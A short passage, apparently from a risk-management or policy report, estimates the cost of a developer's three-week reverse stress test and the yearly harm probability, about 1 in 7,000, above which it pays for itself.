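A developer doesn't need to wait for that trial before running a reverse stress test. If each person's working day costs $2,000, the three-week exercise costs $360,000. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a change that halves the risk of a $50bn harm, then, ignoring the cost of the change, it is worthwhile when the yearly chance of the harm is above about 1 in 7,000. This holds even if the benefit lasts only a year. The same people's time might still be better spent on something else, such as fixing weaknesses they already know about.
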